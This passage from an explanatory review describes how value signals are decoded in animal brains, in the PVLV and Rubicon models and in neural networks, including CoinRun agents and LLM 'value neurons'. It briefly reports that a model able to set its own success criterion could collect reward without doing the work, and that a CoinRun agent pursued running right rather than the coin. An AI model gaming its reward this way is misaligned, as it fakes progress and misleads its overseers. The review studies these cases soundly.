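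The ventral striatum showed the opposite pattern. Decoding there was not significantly better than chance across the group, but it was more accurate in people whose ratings had changed more (r = 0.58, p = 0.003). Accuracy was below chance in some participants. Simulations suggested that this can happen when people learn the wrong associations in some sessions and correct them later, because some of the patterns used to train the decoder then represent the opposite of their labels. The results for the two regions are not fully comparable, because the researchers trained the OFC decoder on the first pictures and the striatal decoder on the second.

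Pauli and colleagues suggest that the OFC may pass its predictions to the striatum, where they affect behaviour. Either way, an experimenter who chose a region only by its average decoding accuracy would have picked the OFC and missed the one region where the decoder's accuracy was related to what people said they liked.

### Reward signals throughout the brain

Signals related to reward are very widespread in the brain, so finding value in one area is less informative than it would be if value were present in only a few. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that run the same experiment, recorded from 279 areas of the mouse brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the results from 139 mice and 75,708 clearly separated neurons. The mice turned a wheel to move a striped pattern to the centre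 of a screen. They received water if they were right, and a burst of noise and a short delay if wrong.

The researchers could use activity from the first 200 milliseconds after the outcome to decode whether a mouse had been right. This worked in nearly every area they analysed, and almost perfectly in many. These areas don't necessarily encode value, because the signal could also come from licking up the water or hearing the unpleasant noise. During rewards, activity in many areas rose and fell together about ten times a second, in time with the licking. Meshulam and colleagues therefore think that movement probably accounts for more of the signal than reward as such.

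They suggest two ways to find out. One is to stimulate the dopamine system directly, which could reward the mouse without any licking. The other is to let the mouse drink its fill and then record the same licking movements when the water is worth less to it. The current data can't answer the question because the experiment compared water with no water and never measured how much a mouse wanted the water.

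Movement is also easy to decode for the wrong reasons. Wheel speed could be decoded from 163 of 201 areas. But the researchers also tried to decode wheel speeds recorded in other sessions, including other mice's sessions, and had some success, because mice tend to turn the wheel in much the same way each time. They counted only the accuracy above that level. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's comparison between sessions works on the same principle.

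Decoding value from a brain area doesn't show that the area computes value. Meshulam and colleagues note that silencing areas with strong decision-related signals has sometimes had little effect on behaviour. Experimenters have to change a signal to learn whether the brain uses it.

### Stimulating the OFC

Changing the signal for one option in the OFC is difficult because cells for different juices are mixed together, so an electrode beside a cell for apple juice will usually stimulate cells for grape juice too. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, by Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues (2020), reports two experiments in monkeys that avoided this problem.

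The first used range adaptation, which makes a few extra spikes stand for a larger increase in value in a cell adapted to a wider range. If a current adds s spikes per second, the formula for range adaptation implies that it has the same effect as raising the value by

s × ΔV/Δ

where ΔV is the range of values on offer and Δ is the cell's range of firing rates. Suppose Δ is 20, the values of juice A have a range of 10, and those of juice B have a range of 4. A current that adds 2 spikes per second to every cell would raise the apparent value of A by 2 × 10/20 = 1 and that of B by 2 × 4/20 = 0.4. The monkey should therefore choose A more often, even though the current affects both groups of cells equally.

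A weak current shifted choices towards the juice with the wider range. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because there is no obvious reason why a general disturbance, such as a distracting sensation, would shift choices in that direction.

In the second experiment, the monkeys saw the two offers one after the other, so the researchers could stimulate during just one. A strong current tended to shift choices towards the offer shown without stimulation. At the highest current, stimulation during the second offer also made choices less consistent, but stimulation during the first did not. A monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen both, so this timing suggests the current disrupted the comparison as well as the values.

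The experiments show that changing OFC activity can change a choice. WashU Medicine, the group's medical school, went a little too far in describing the results as showing that values computed in the OFC are a necessary part of making a choice. To show that the activity is necessary, the researchers would have to remove it. A strong current can also affect the areas to which the stimulated cells connect. Padoa-Schioppa thinks the same circuit probably also underlies choices about careers and marriage, but these experiments tested only choices about juice.

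### Value for learning

An animal uses value to learn as well as to choose, because it needs a stored expected value to calculate the reward prediction error it learns from. In most experiments, the animal learns about the same options it chooses between, so the two uses are hard to separate. Miller and colleagues separated them with a two-step task.

A rat first chose between two upper ports. One made the left lower port light up 80 per cent of the time and the right lower port 20 per cent, and the other did the reverse. The rat then had to go to the lit port. At any time, one lower port gave water on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these probabilities swapped without warning.

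Suppose that a rat expects water on 70 per cent of visits to the left lower port and 30 per cent of visits to the right. One upper port leads left 80 per cent of the time, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The other leads left 20 per cent of the time, so it is worth 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. A signal used for choosing between the upper ports should reflect these two values. The rat should choose the first port, but one time in five it will end up at the right lower port. A signal used for learning should then reflect 0.3, the value of the port the rat has reached.

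The researchers recorded 477 units, each a single neuron or a small group of neurons, from the OFC of six rats. When the rat reached the lower port, 36 per cent of the units followed that port's value. At most 7 per cent followed the difference in value between the upper ports, and at most 13 per cent followed the value of the upper port the rat had chosen. To guard against the effects of drift, the researchers compared these results with those they got after shifting the whole sequence of trials relative to the neural activity. The signals were small, and even at its peak the lower port's value explained less than 1 per cent of the remaining variation in firing across all the units.

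In nine other rats, the researchers used light to silence the OFC on a small share of trials. When they silenced it as the rat reached the lower port, the rat's next choice depended less on past rewards and on its knowledge of which upper port led where (p = 0.0007). When they silenced it later, from the end of the reward until the next choice, they detected no effect (p = 0.64).

The details of the first effect show what the rats had lost. A simple rule for learning is

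new value = 0.5 × old value + 0.5 × reward

If no water comes, an old value of 0.8 falls to 0.4, and an old value of 0.2 falls to 0.1. If silencing the OFC removes the old value and the rat uses an average of 0.5 in its place, the new value is 0.25 in both cases, so the rat has lost what it learned on earlier trials. The latest outcome still counts as much as before, because water would give 0.75 instead of 0.25.

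The rats behaved in roughly this way. Silencing the OFC did not significantly change the influence of that trial's outcome, but it reduced the influence of the previous two trials' outcomes. In simulations, the same pattern appeared when the old value's role in learning was weakened, but not when value's role in choosing or the role of the reward itself was weakened. The researchers concluded that the OFC supplies the expected value to a learning process elsewhere in the brain.

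An experimenter who decoded value from these rats would mainly learn how likely a rat thought it was to get water at the port it had just reached. That is useful for finding out what the rat has learned, but a poor guide to which upper port it is about to choose. Miller and colleagues also used only one kind of reward, a fixed-size drop of water, so their "value" signal could just as well be an expectation of water.

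### Why the experiments disagree

One possible explanation is that monkeys and rats use the OFC differently. In monkeys, a neighbouring area further to the side may perform some functions of the rat OFC. But the difference isn't simply between rodents and primates, because Kuwabara and colleagues found that inactivating the OFC disrupted mice's choices between juices, much as strong stimulation disrupted monkeys' choices.

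Another possibility is that the OFC matters for choices between different kinds of goods, such as apple juice and grape juice, and not for choices between two routes to the same water. This would explain the results in monkeys and mice as well as those of Miller and colleagues. However, when rats chose between rewards of different flavours, silencing the OFC did not affect their established preferences. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports this for the medial part, after similar work on the lateral part. But *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* found that rats needed both the OFC and the dorsomedial striatum to make economic decisions, so even the results from rats conflict.

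Miller and colleagues offer a third explanation, which accounts for more of the evidence. The OFC may be necessary when an animal must update what it is going to do, but not when it repeats a choice it has already settled. Silencing the OFC stops rats from choosing a flavour less often after they have just eaten their fill of it. It also stops them from settling on a stable preference within a session when they face a new pair of familiar flavours. In the two-step task, the update has to happen between one trial's outcome and the next choice. In the monkeys' task, where the amounts of juice change from trial to trial, the update may happen while the monkey is looking at the offers, in which case it would look like part of the choice.

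The experiments also used different methods, stimulation in monkeys and silencing in rats. Adding activity to a circuit can change a choice even if the animal could have chosen well without that circuit, so both results could be correct. A fairer comparison would silence the OFC in both species during the same task, first with familiar offers and then just after the animals had eaten their fill of one of the foods. If the third explanation is right, silencing should have little effect on the familiar choices in either species, but should stop both from turning away from the food they had just eaten.

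## Where the PVLV and Rubicon models store learned value

An experimenter who records from a rat's brain sees a small sample of its neurons and hardly any of the connections that hold what it has learned. In a computer model, anyone can look up the activity of every unit and the strength of every connection, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean. In PVLV and Rubicon, the numbers are easier to interpret in the parts whose meaning the designers fixed than in the parts they left the models to learn.

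### From PVLV to Rubicon

O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues introduced PVLV ("primary value, learned value") in 2007 to explain why dopamine cells come to fire at a cue and stop firing at the reward it predicts. The primary value system, in the ventral striatum, is essentially the Rescorla–Wagner model. It learns to expect rewards and inhibits the dopamine cells when those rewards arrive. The learned value system, in the central amygdala, learns about cues and excites the dopamine cells.

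The main alternative, temporal-difference learning, uses one mechanism for both changes, so the burst at the reward should shrink as the burst at the cue grows. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence against this. Early in training, dopamine cells burst at both the cue and the reward. When the reward comes more than about four seconds after the cue, the burst at the cue still develops, but the burst at the reward barely shrinks, even after extensive training.

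Mollick and colleagues' version of PVLV is much larger than the original. It adds the BLA, separate pathways for rewards and punishments, and the lateral habenula, a small structure that can make dopamine cells pause. For each outcome, one set of units learns evidence for it and an opposing set learns evidence against it.

The 2020 version assumes that the OFC keeps an expectation of the reward active until the reward comes. This explains why dopamine cells burst when a reward comes early but, oddly, don't pause at the usual time, when no reward comes. If the early reward clears the expectation from the OFC, no reward is expected at the usual time, so the cells don't pause. However, Mollick and colleagues did not simulate how the OFC holds the expectation, and gave the model a simplified version of the expectation as an input.

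Rubicon, which now contains PVLV, does simulate this, and it adds drives, costs and several frontal areas. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Rubicon*, a page in the Axon project's online textbook, traces the name to a theory by the psychologists Heckhausen and Gollwitzer. The theory compares committing to a goal to Caesar crossing the Rubicon river, after which he could not easily turn back. Before committing, the model compares costs and benefits cautiously. Afterwards, its valuations depend mainly on progress towards the chosen goal, an idea already in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014).

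Where to read value from a trained model depends on the model's version. The 2007 PVLV model stored learned value in the central amygdala. In Rubicon, the basolateral amygdala (BLA) learns what cues predict, and the central amygdala only combines the BLA's signals through fixed connections. The location of overall utility has also changed. *BOA = BG, OFC, ACC* (2023), the guide to an earlier Rubicon simulation, places it in the anterior cingulate cortex. Later versions place it in the prelimbic cortex and represent costs in the anterior cingulate.

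*Rubicon Goal-Driven Motivated Behavior Model*, a piece of technical documentation, gives the fullest account of the equations. The copy used here is from early 2025, so some details may have changed. The textbook's page on Rubicon has no equations, and still has only a to-do note for the amygdala, ventral striatum, PVLV and drives.

### One trial from cue to outcome

Suppose a simulated rat is hungry and has learned that a tone comes before food. The model runs in steps of about a fifth of a second. When the tone starts, the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that responds to new stimuli, triggers a release of acetylcholine, which lets the model choose a goal and learn at that moment. Meanwhile, the tone activates the BLA's units for food, which activate the OFC's representation of food.

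Other frontal areas contribute an estimate of the effort involved and a plan of action. The areas influence one another until they settle on a single proposal, such as "walk forward and eat". At this stage, activity in the OFC shows what the rat is considering but may still reject.

The ventral striatum decides whether to adopt the proposal, with "Go" units favouring it and "No" units opposing it. If the Go units win, the ventral striatum releases part of the thalamus from inhibition, which locks the proposal in place across the frontal areas. The OFC then keeps "food" active even if the tone stops. Only some OFC units do this, while others follow the current situation. A decoder for the rat's goal therefore needs to read the units that keep the goal active.

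While the rat walks, other units in the ventral striatum, called *patch* units, use the maintained goal to predict when the reward will come and how large it will be. When the rat eats, the dopamine signal is the value of the food minus the patch units' prediction from the previous time step. The signal adjusts the connections in the ventral striatum, and the OFC stops maintaining the goal.

### How the BLA learns a cue

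The BLA has to connect a tone with food that may come several seconds later. It does this with a *trace*, a temporary mark on each connection from a unit that was active when the cue appeared:

trace = ACh × S

ACh is the level of acetylcholine and S is the activity of the sending unit, which responds to the tone. When the food arrives, the connection changes by

weight change = rate × trace × R × (R − Rp)

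The rate is a constant that sets the speed of learning, R is the activity of the receiving BLA unit when the food arrives, and Rp is that unit's activity one step earlier.

Suppose the rate is 0.5 and the trace is 1. The tone stays on until the food arrives. The tone alone activates the BLA's food unit to a level equal to the connection's weight, and the food activates the unit to 1.

| Trial | Weight before | Rp | R | Weight change | Weight after |
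|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 | 0.75 |

On the second trial, the tone has already half-activated the food unit, so the food adds less and the connection grows half as much. A third trial would add 0.125. With these simple numbers, the weight changes in the same way as V in the Rescorla–Wagner model.

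The extra R in the formula limits learning to units that are active at the outcome. A water unit with R = 0 doesn't change when food arrives, however active the tone made it beforehand. Dopamine doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects learning indirectly by changing the activity of BLA units.

Acetylcholine also limits what the model learns. Once the rat has committed to a goal, the frontal areas suppress acetylcholine to prevent distraction. If the acetylcholine level fell from 1 to 0.2, a new cue would leave a trace a fifth as strong, and the rat would learn a fifth as much about it.

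### How the ventral striatum learns to expect a reward

The patch units follow a different rule:

weight change = rate × D × Sp × Rp

D is the dopamine factor, which depends on the value of the reward received minus the value predicted. Sp and Rp are the activities of the sending and receiving units on the step before the reward. Using these earlier activities makes the units learn to predict the reward and not just respond to it.

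Suppose a single patch unit makes the prediction, its activity equals its weight, and its weight is already 0.6. The reward is worth 1, the rate is 0.5 and Sp is 1. Then D = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the weight grows by 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.12. On the next trial the prediction is 0.72, D falls to 0.28, and the weight grows by only about 0.10. The dopamine signal and the weight change both shrink, although the food reward is still worth 1.

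The full model has two opposing groups of patch units, one with D1 dopamine receptors and one with D2. The prediction is the activity of the D1 units minus that of the D2 units. D has the opposite sign for the D2 units, so they learn when a reward is worse than expected. They also help keep the prediction close to zero until the reward is due.

The BLA's weights therefore store which outcome follows the tone, while the patch units' weights store how much reward to expect and when.

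### US pools and drives

The designers divide the BLA into *US pools*, groups of units that each stand for one outcome, such as food or water. Each outcome activates its own pool without any learning, so the pool that stands for food is fixed before training starts. The model learns the connections from cues to pools. The first pool is reserved for novelty. Any new cue activates it by default until the rat learns what outcome, if any, the cue leads to. This activation gives the rat a reason to explore.

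The ventral striatum has pools that match those in the BLA, but each also needs input from its drive. The BLA pool for food responds to the tone even in a rat that has just eaten, but the striatal pool for food can fire only if the rat is hungry. The table shows this for a hungry rat and a thirsty one, where the tone signals food and the light signals water. The active drive is 0.8, the other is 0, and the striatal pool's activity is the BLA pool's activity times the drive.

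| Rat and cue | BLA food pool | BLA water pool | Striatal food pool | Striatal water pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, tone | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Hungry, light | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Thirsty, tone | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thirsty, light | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 |

Reading the BLA gives the same result for both rats, so it shows what they expect but not what they want. The striatal pools show which outcome a rat is ready to pursue, but a pool could be inactive either because the rat has learned nothing about the cue or because the drive is inactive.

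An active striatal pool can also be misleading. It fires only when its drive is active, but inputs from the OFC and anterior cingulate can help activate it even when the cue predicts something else. A thirsty rat might therefore pursue the tone as if it led to water. *BOA = BG, OFC, ACC* lists this as an error for users to monitor. When the rat gets no water, a drop in dopamine should correct the error.

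Drives matter again when the outcome arrives. Rubicon multiplies the amount of each outcome by its drive and a fixed weight, adds up the results, and compresses the total with the formula

value = 1 − 1/(1 + g × total)

where g is a constant. If g is 2 and the weight is 1, one unit of food is worth 0.62 at a hunger of 0.8 and 0.17 at a hunger of 0.1. Two units at the higher hunger are worth 0.76, which is well short of double.

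The real amygdala doesn't separate expecting from wanting as neatly as the model does. In people, the amygdala's response to a picture fell when Gottfried and colleagues devalued the odour that the picture predicted. The model's documentation presents its account of each brain area as a hypothesis. A clean reading from the model's BLA therefore doesn't show that the same reading would work in an animal.

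### Noticing that nothing happened

To learn that a tone no longer predicts food, the rat has to notice that the food hasn't come, even though its absence looks the same as any other moment without food. In Rubicon, the absence matters because the OFC is still holding the expectation of food, and the rat has to decide when to give up on it.

The documentation assigns this decision to the lateral habenula. The probability of giving up is

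P = G / (G + C)

where G is the total weight of the reasons to give up and C is the total weight of the reasons to continue. Three things contribute to them: the cost so far compared with the expected benefit, whether the usual time for the reward has passed, and whether the rat is still getting closer to the goal. With weights of 1, 2 and 1 for these,

G = cost + 2E(1 − u) − progress

C = benefit + 2(1 − E)u + progress

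E is the sum of the patch units' predictions so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and u is how much those predictions are still changing. E is high and u is low once the reward is overdue.

Early in the trial, the cost might be 0.2, the benefit 0.8, E 0.1, u 0.5 and progress 0.1. Then G = 0.2, C = 1.8 and P = 0.1. By default, the rat never gives up while P is below 0.5, so it continues. Later, the cost has risen to 0.6, E is 0.9, u is 0.1 and progress has stopped. Now G = 2.22 and C = 0.82, and the rat has a 73 per cent chance of giving up.

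When the rat gives up, dopamine falls, acetylcholine rises as it would if an outcome had arrived, and the OFC stops maintaining the goal. The fall in dopamine should reflect the wasted effort as well as the missing food.

### Extinction without erasure

Rubicon stores extinction in a separate BLA layer with the same pools, similar to the separate fear and extinction neurons that Herry and colleagues found in mice. When the rat gives up on food, the expectation in the OFC activates the food pool in this opposing layer, and the tone's connections to that pool then grow stronger.

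Suppose the tone's weight in the acquisition layer is 0.9. When no food comes, the activity of that layer's food unit falls from 0.9 to 0.2. With a rate of 0.5 and a trace of 1, the BLA rule gives a change of 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.9) = −0.07. However, the model multiplies reductions in this layer by 0.01, so the weight falls by only 0.0007. In the opposing layer, the weight starts at 0 and grows as quickly as the acquisition weight did.

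The central amygdala's output is the acquisition signal minus the opposing signal. For simplicity, the table sets each signal equal to its weight and uses the same −0.0007 on every trial.

| Trials without food | Acquisition weight | Opposing weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.500 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.899 | 0.750 | 0.149 |
| 3 | 0.898 | 0.875 | 0.023 |

After three trials the output is close to zero, although the original weight has hardly changed. The opposing layer also receives information about the setting. If the rat hears the tone in a different box and the opposing layer stays silent, the output returns to 0.898.

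The opposing layer also inhibits the acquisition units directly and strengthens the "No" side of the ventral striatum. Activity in all of these areas could therefore look as if the rat had forgotten the tone. To see that it hasn't, a researcher has to inspect the weights, or silence the opposing layer and play the tone again. Both are much simpler in a model than in an animal.

The designers intend extinction to work this way, but the documentation describes some of the mechanisms as "somewhat brittle". It also lists outstanding problems, including an opposing layer that was too weak to extinguish responses in the project's conditioning simulation.

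### What can be read in each area

The table lists what each part of Rubicon is meant to represent. The infralimbic and prelimbic cortex are areas on the inner surface of the rat's frontal lobe.

| Area | What it represents | What designers fix | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLA | Which outcome a cue predicts | One pool per outcome | Connections from cues to pools |
| OFC | The expected outcome | The outcome signals it has to predict | Activity patterns that predict them |
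| Infralimbic cortex | How good or bad the outcome is, without its details | Separate layers for good and bad outcomes | Patterns that predict OFC activity |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | The cost of acting | Signals for time and effort | Patterns that predict the total cost |
| Prelimbic cortex | Overall utility | That it predicts infralimbic and cingulate activity | How to combine benefits and costs |
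| Ventral striatum, patch units | The timing and size of the reward | Opposing D1 and D2 units | When to respond and how strongly |
| Ventral striatum, Go and No units | Whether to pursue the outcome | Which drive each pool needs | Which proposals are worth pursuing |

The BLA is the easiest area to read, because an observer can check which labelled pool a cue activates. The prelimbic cortex is much harder to read, because the designers specify what it has to predict without assigning a meaning to each unit. An outside observer would need to train a decoder, with the usual risk of decoding something that only correlates with utility.

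Rubicon already contains a decoder of this kind, which estimates the value of the expected outcome. The infralimbic cortex sends its signal to a layer of units, each with a preferred value chosen by the designers. The estimate is the average of these preferred values, weighted by the units' activity. If five units prefer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and their activities are 0, 0.2, 1, 0.6 and 0.2, the estimate is 1.2/2 = 0.6. The spread of activity across the units shows how uncertain the estimate is.

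The model uses this estimate as the benefit when it decides whether to give up, so the decoded number is part of the mechanism for that decision. This is a stronger link than a correlation found from outside. But the estimate is a prediction and can be wrong if the infralimbic cortex has learned badly.

### Money and approval

People spend much of their time pursuing things that don't directly meet a bodily need. The documentation explains this with *stimulus substitution*, in which an arbitrary stimulus comes to act as an unconditioned stimulus (US) because it reliably leads to one. Money is the standard example. A goal with no link to a built-in US can only mark progress towards something else.

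The BLA rule suggests how a substitute could pass its value on to an earlier cue. Suppose a coin has led to food so often that it activates the food pool to 0.8, and a light now comes before the coin. With a rate of 0.5 and a trace of 1, the light's connection to the food pool grows by 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.32 when the coin appears, even though no food has arrived. Psychologists call this *second-order conditioning*. A software setting controls its strength, and the effect is off by default.

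In this example, the coin has no pool of its own, so someone who looked at the BLA would see "food" whether the rat expected a pellet or a coin. The documentation doesn't specify whether a substitute would eventually get its own representation, but discusses the subject among the questions for future versions.

Designers could also give money and approval their own drives from the start. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Emotion* lists social needs and resources such as money alongside hunger and thirst. Rubicon can have any number of needs, each with its own drive and USs. The documentation describes social approval as one of people's strongest motivations, so approval may not need to be learned as a substitute. A person might then work on something difficult to impress others, and the achievement could become a substitute for approval.

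The requirement for a reliable link to a built-in US is partly a safeguard. If the model could set its own criterion for success, it could accept any outcome and collect the reward without doing the work. The documentation compares this to heroin addiction. One proposed remedy is to compare the outcome with the expectation the OFC has held since the model chose the goal, so the model can't lower its standards halfway through. Another is social pressure, because people get angry with those who break promises. The documentation describes both remedies briefly, without equations.

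### What the models have been tested on

The evidence for PVLV comes mostly from conditioning experiments. Mollick and colleagues compared the 2020 model with findings on extinction, second-order conditioning, and *conditioned inhibition*, in which a cue signals that an expected reward will not come. The model reproduced a wide range of these findings, including some that a simple prediction error can't explain. But it is also far more complicated than a simple prediction error, so it has more ways to fit the data. *PVLV* (2023) describes a newer simulation of conditioning with rewards and punishments.

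The simulation in *BOA = BG, OFC, ACC* adds a choice of goal. The simulated animal turns left or right until it sees a cue for something it currently needs, then moves forward and consumes it. A built-in routine produces the right behaviour at first, and the model's motor cortex gradually learns to take over. This version did not include an extinction test.

*BOA = BG, OFC, ACC* (2024) describes a later version that puts a simulated rodent in a maze with several arms. *Rubicon Choose Results* (2024) reports tests with six arms, each with its own cue, and 25 runs per condition. Each of three kinds of outcome was available from one better arm and one worse arm. The worse arms gave a less reliable or smaller reward, or took more effort.

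The model learned to favour the better arms in all three cases. The effect was strongest for reliability, even though the worse arms still gave a reward 80 per cent of the time. Each missing reward strengthened the BLA's opposing layer, which then made the model less likely to choose that arm. After varying this layer's strength, the researchers concluded that the BLA and the frontal areas contributed about equally to the choices.

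Smaller rewards produced no difference in the opposing layer, but the BLA's acquisition layer and the frontal areas still distinguished the arms. The same preference can therefore appear in different parts of the model, depending on how the model acquired it. The preference for larger rewards also weakened with training, because the model learned to predict the difference and its dopamine signals for the two kinds of arm became more alike.

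These results come from preliminary notes on a simple maze task. The "bad" arms were only less good than the others, and the model could not compare two arms directly. According to Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, the project is still working on motivation in rodents and plans to move on to monkeys and then people. None of the tests involved money, approval or any other learned substitute for a basic reward.

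## Value readouts in artificial neural networks

Unlike Rubicon, most artificial neural networks have no labelled units, so a researcher who wants to read value from one has much the same problem as a neuroscientist recording from the OFC. But the researcher can record every unit, replay the same situation as often as needed, and set any unit to any level. Once training stops, the same input always produces the same activity, so the slow drift that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein warned about is no longer a problem.

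### A game-playing agent's estimate of value

Some networks output a value directly, so the researcher doesn't need a decoder. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) examines a network that learned by trial and error to play the video game CoinRun. The player runs and jumps through a randomly generated level, avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava, to reach a coin at the far end. The coin is the only reward. At each step, the network receives one image of the game and outputs a probability for each possible action and an estimate of value.

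The value is the probability of reaching the coin, reduced by 0.1 per cent for every step of delay. A coin that the agent is certain to reach in 105 steps therefore has a value of 0.999¹⁰⁵ = 0.90, the same as a 90 per cent chance of reaching a coin immediately. To find out what determined the value, the researchers calculated how much each object in the image raised or lowered it.

They then searched for moments when events turned out much better or worse than the network had estimated. At one, the value jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the network had mistaken the player's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw.

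Both errors lasted a single step and didn't affect what the agent did. In this type of network, the value estimate helps improve the action probabilities during training but doesn't determine which action the agent takes. Miller and colleagues think the rat OFC plays a similar role, supplying an expected value for learning.

Hilton and colleagues tested their understanding of the network by editing its connections to make it blind to buzzsaws. They ran each version on 10,000 levels.

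| Version | Levels failed because of a buzzsaw |
|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% |
| Network edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% |
| Original network, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% |

The edit barely changed the failures from other causes, so the units the researchers had found did detect buzzsaws. But the edit had only 39 per cent of the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible. The network must have had other ways of detecting them, which the researchers had not found even with access to every unit.

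Interpretability also depended on the training. Two researchers subjectively judged 84 per cent of the features they examined to be interpretable in networks trained on 100,000 levels, but only 20 per cent in networks trained on 100. The networks trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of those levels but fewer than two-thirds of new ones. In one of them, the value rose smoothly towards the end of the level, which suggests that the network had memorised how long each level took, though this would have looked like an excellent value signal on the familiar levels.

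Even an accurate value estimate would not have shown what the agent wanted. The coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent that wanted the coin and an agent that simply ran to the right would both have earned the reward. When other researchers later moved the coin, agents trained on the usual levels tended to run to the end without it. The value estimate is trained to predict the designers' reward, but the agent may be pursuing something else that coincided with that reward in training.

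### Value neurons in language models

A *large language model* (LLM) writes text one word or part of a word at a time. Most LLMs have no output for value, so Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a decoder to estimate it in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They defined value as the probability that the model will answer correctly if it continues from its current position. They use "neuron" to mean one number in the list that each layer of the model passes on.

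The decoder was a small neural network that took the activity of one layer's neurons as input. Training pushed each of its estimates towards the next one, and the last estimate towards the result, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the estimates during a wrong answer are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, the errors are 0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. These errors are essentially reward prediction errors, and training adjusts the decoder to reduce the sum of their squares.

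The researchers ranked the neurons by the strength of their connections to the decoder and removed the weakest. The decoder did about as well with 1 per cent of the neurons as with all of them. The researchers call this 1 per cent *value neurons*.

Xu and colleagues tested how well these neurons predict whether the model will answer a question correctly, reading them after the model had received the question but before it began its answer. The score is the probability that the estimate is higher for a question the model gets right than for one it gets wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows averages over four models and two sets of questions.

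| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear decoder using all neurons | 0.60 |
| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.52 |
| Probability of the model's first word | 0.48 |

Here, unlike in Knutson's shopping experiment, the internal signal was a better predictor than self-report on average. But its advantage over question length was small, and the researchers used whichever number of neurons gave the best score, which favors their method. In the smallest model, question length predicted success better than the value neurons did on both sets of questions. In a separate test, value neurons scored above 0.8 by the end of an answer, when there was more information to use.

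The value neurons partly overlapped between sets of problems, and also between versions of a model. The researchers compared a base model with two versions that other groups had trained further by rewarding correct answers. Roughly 45 per cent of the base model's value neurons were also value neurons in each version, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. These models are closely related, so the comparison doesn't show that an unrelated model would have value neurons in the same places.

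### Dopamine neurons and unexpected progress

Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that signal a change in the chance of success. They divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer several times from each break. If 3 out of 10 attempts succeed before a paragraph and 8 out of 10 succeed after it, the paragraph has raised the chance of success by 0.5. A second decoder learned to predict these changes, and it again needed only a small share of the neurons, which the researchers call *dopamine neurons*.

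In the researchers' examples, one such neuron peaked when the model found an important step and dipped when it made a mistake. The relationship was much weaker across the whole set of problems, where the decoder's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the measured changes, even though the researchers had excluded all changes of 0.3 or less.

The signal was still useful. The researchers had three models write four versions of each paragraph and used the decoder to choose one. The models solved 72.3 per cent of a set of mathematics problems this way, compared with 66.1 per cent when the researchers chose at random.

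### Switching off the value neurons

A network may not use a signal that can be decoded from it, so the researchers also set neurons to zero in one layer at a time and measured the effect. The model normally solved 75.2 per cent of the mathematics problems.

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without the same number of random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
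| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

These neurons clearly matter, but perhaps not because they carry value. An accuracy of 1.2 per cent could mean that the model had stopped producing sensible text. Xu and colleagues tried to rule out general damage with two tests of factual recall. Accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points on one and fell by 3.0 on the other. However, they ran these tests on layer 2, where switching off the value neurons had harmed mathematical performance least.

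A mathematics problem also takes many steps, so slight damage adds up. If the model gets each of 20 steps right 99 per cent of the time, it solves 82 per cent of problems. If damage lowers its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it solves only 36 per cent. The same damage would hardly affect a one-step factual question. The drop in layer 2 could therefore come from slight general damage rather than the loss of a value signal.

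The researchers call the evidence preliminary. They also note that a decoder trained on different answers might have picked out different neurons, and that some of the neurons they switched off may simply have had unusually large activity. But switching off several groups of neurons already known for extreme activity or importance did much less harm than switching off the value neurons.

### Predicting success and wanting it

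An LLM could contain an accurate estimate of whether its answer will be correct whatever it wants, and even if it wants nothing, just as a student can accurately predict an exam mark without caring about the exam. Xu and colleagues say that "value" and "dopamine" are analogies, and that they chose the neurons by training decoders rather than by identifying cell types.

The comparison with the base model also suggests that the value neurons track something other than a want. Many of them existed before the training that rewarded correct answers. This would make sense if they reflect how hard a problem is or how well the work is going, since a model could learn either from text alone.

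An experiment could separate expected success from subjective value by adapting the approach of Howard and Kahnt, who matched rewards for value to find signals for the rewards' identity. The experimenter would choose pairs of tasks that a model completes equally often, say 80 per cent of the time, but where it consistently prefers one task when free to choose. A signal for expected success should be the same for both tasks in a pair, while a signal for subjective value should be higher for the preferred task.

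### Preferences inferred from choices

That experiment needs a measure of what the model prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs choices across many scenarios and checked whether the answers fit a *utility function*, which places every outcome on a single scale. They found that the answers of more capable models fit better.

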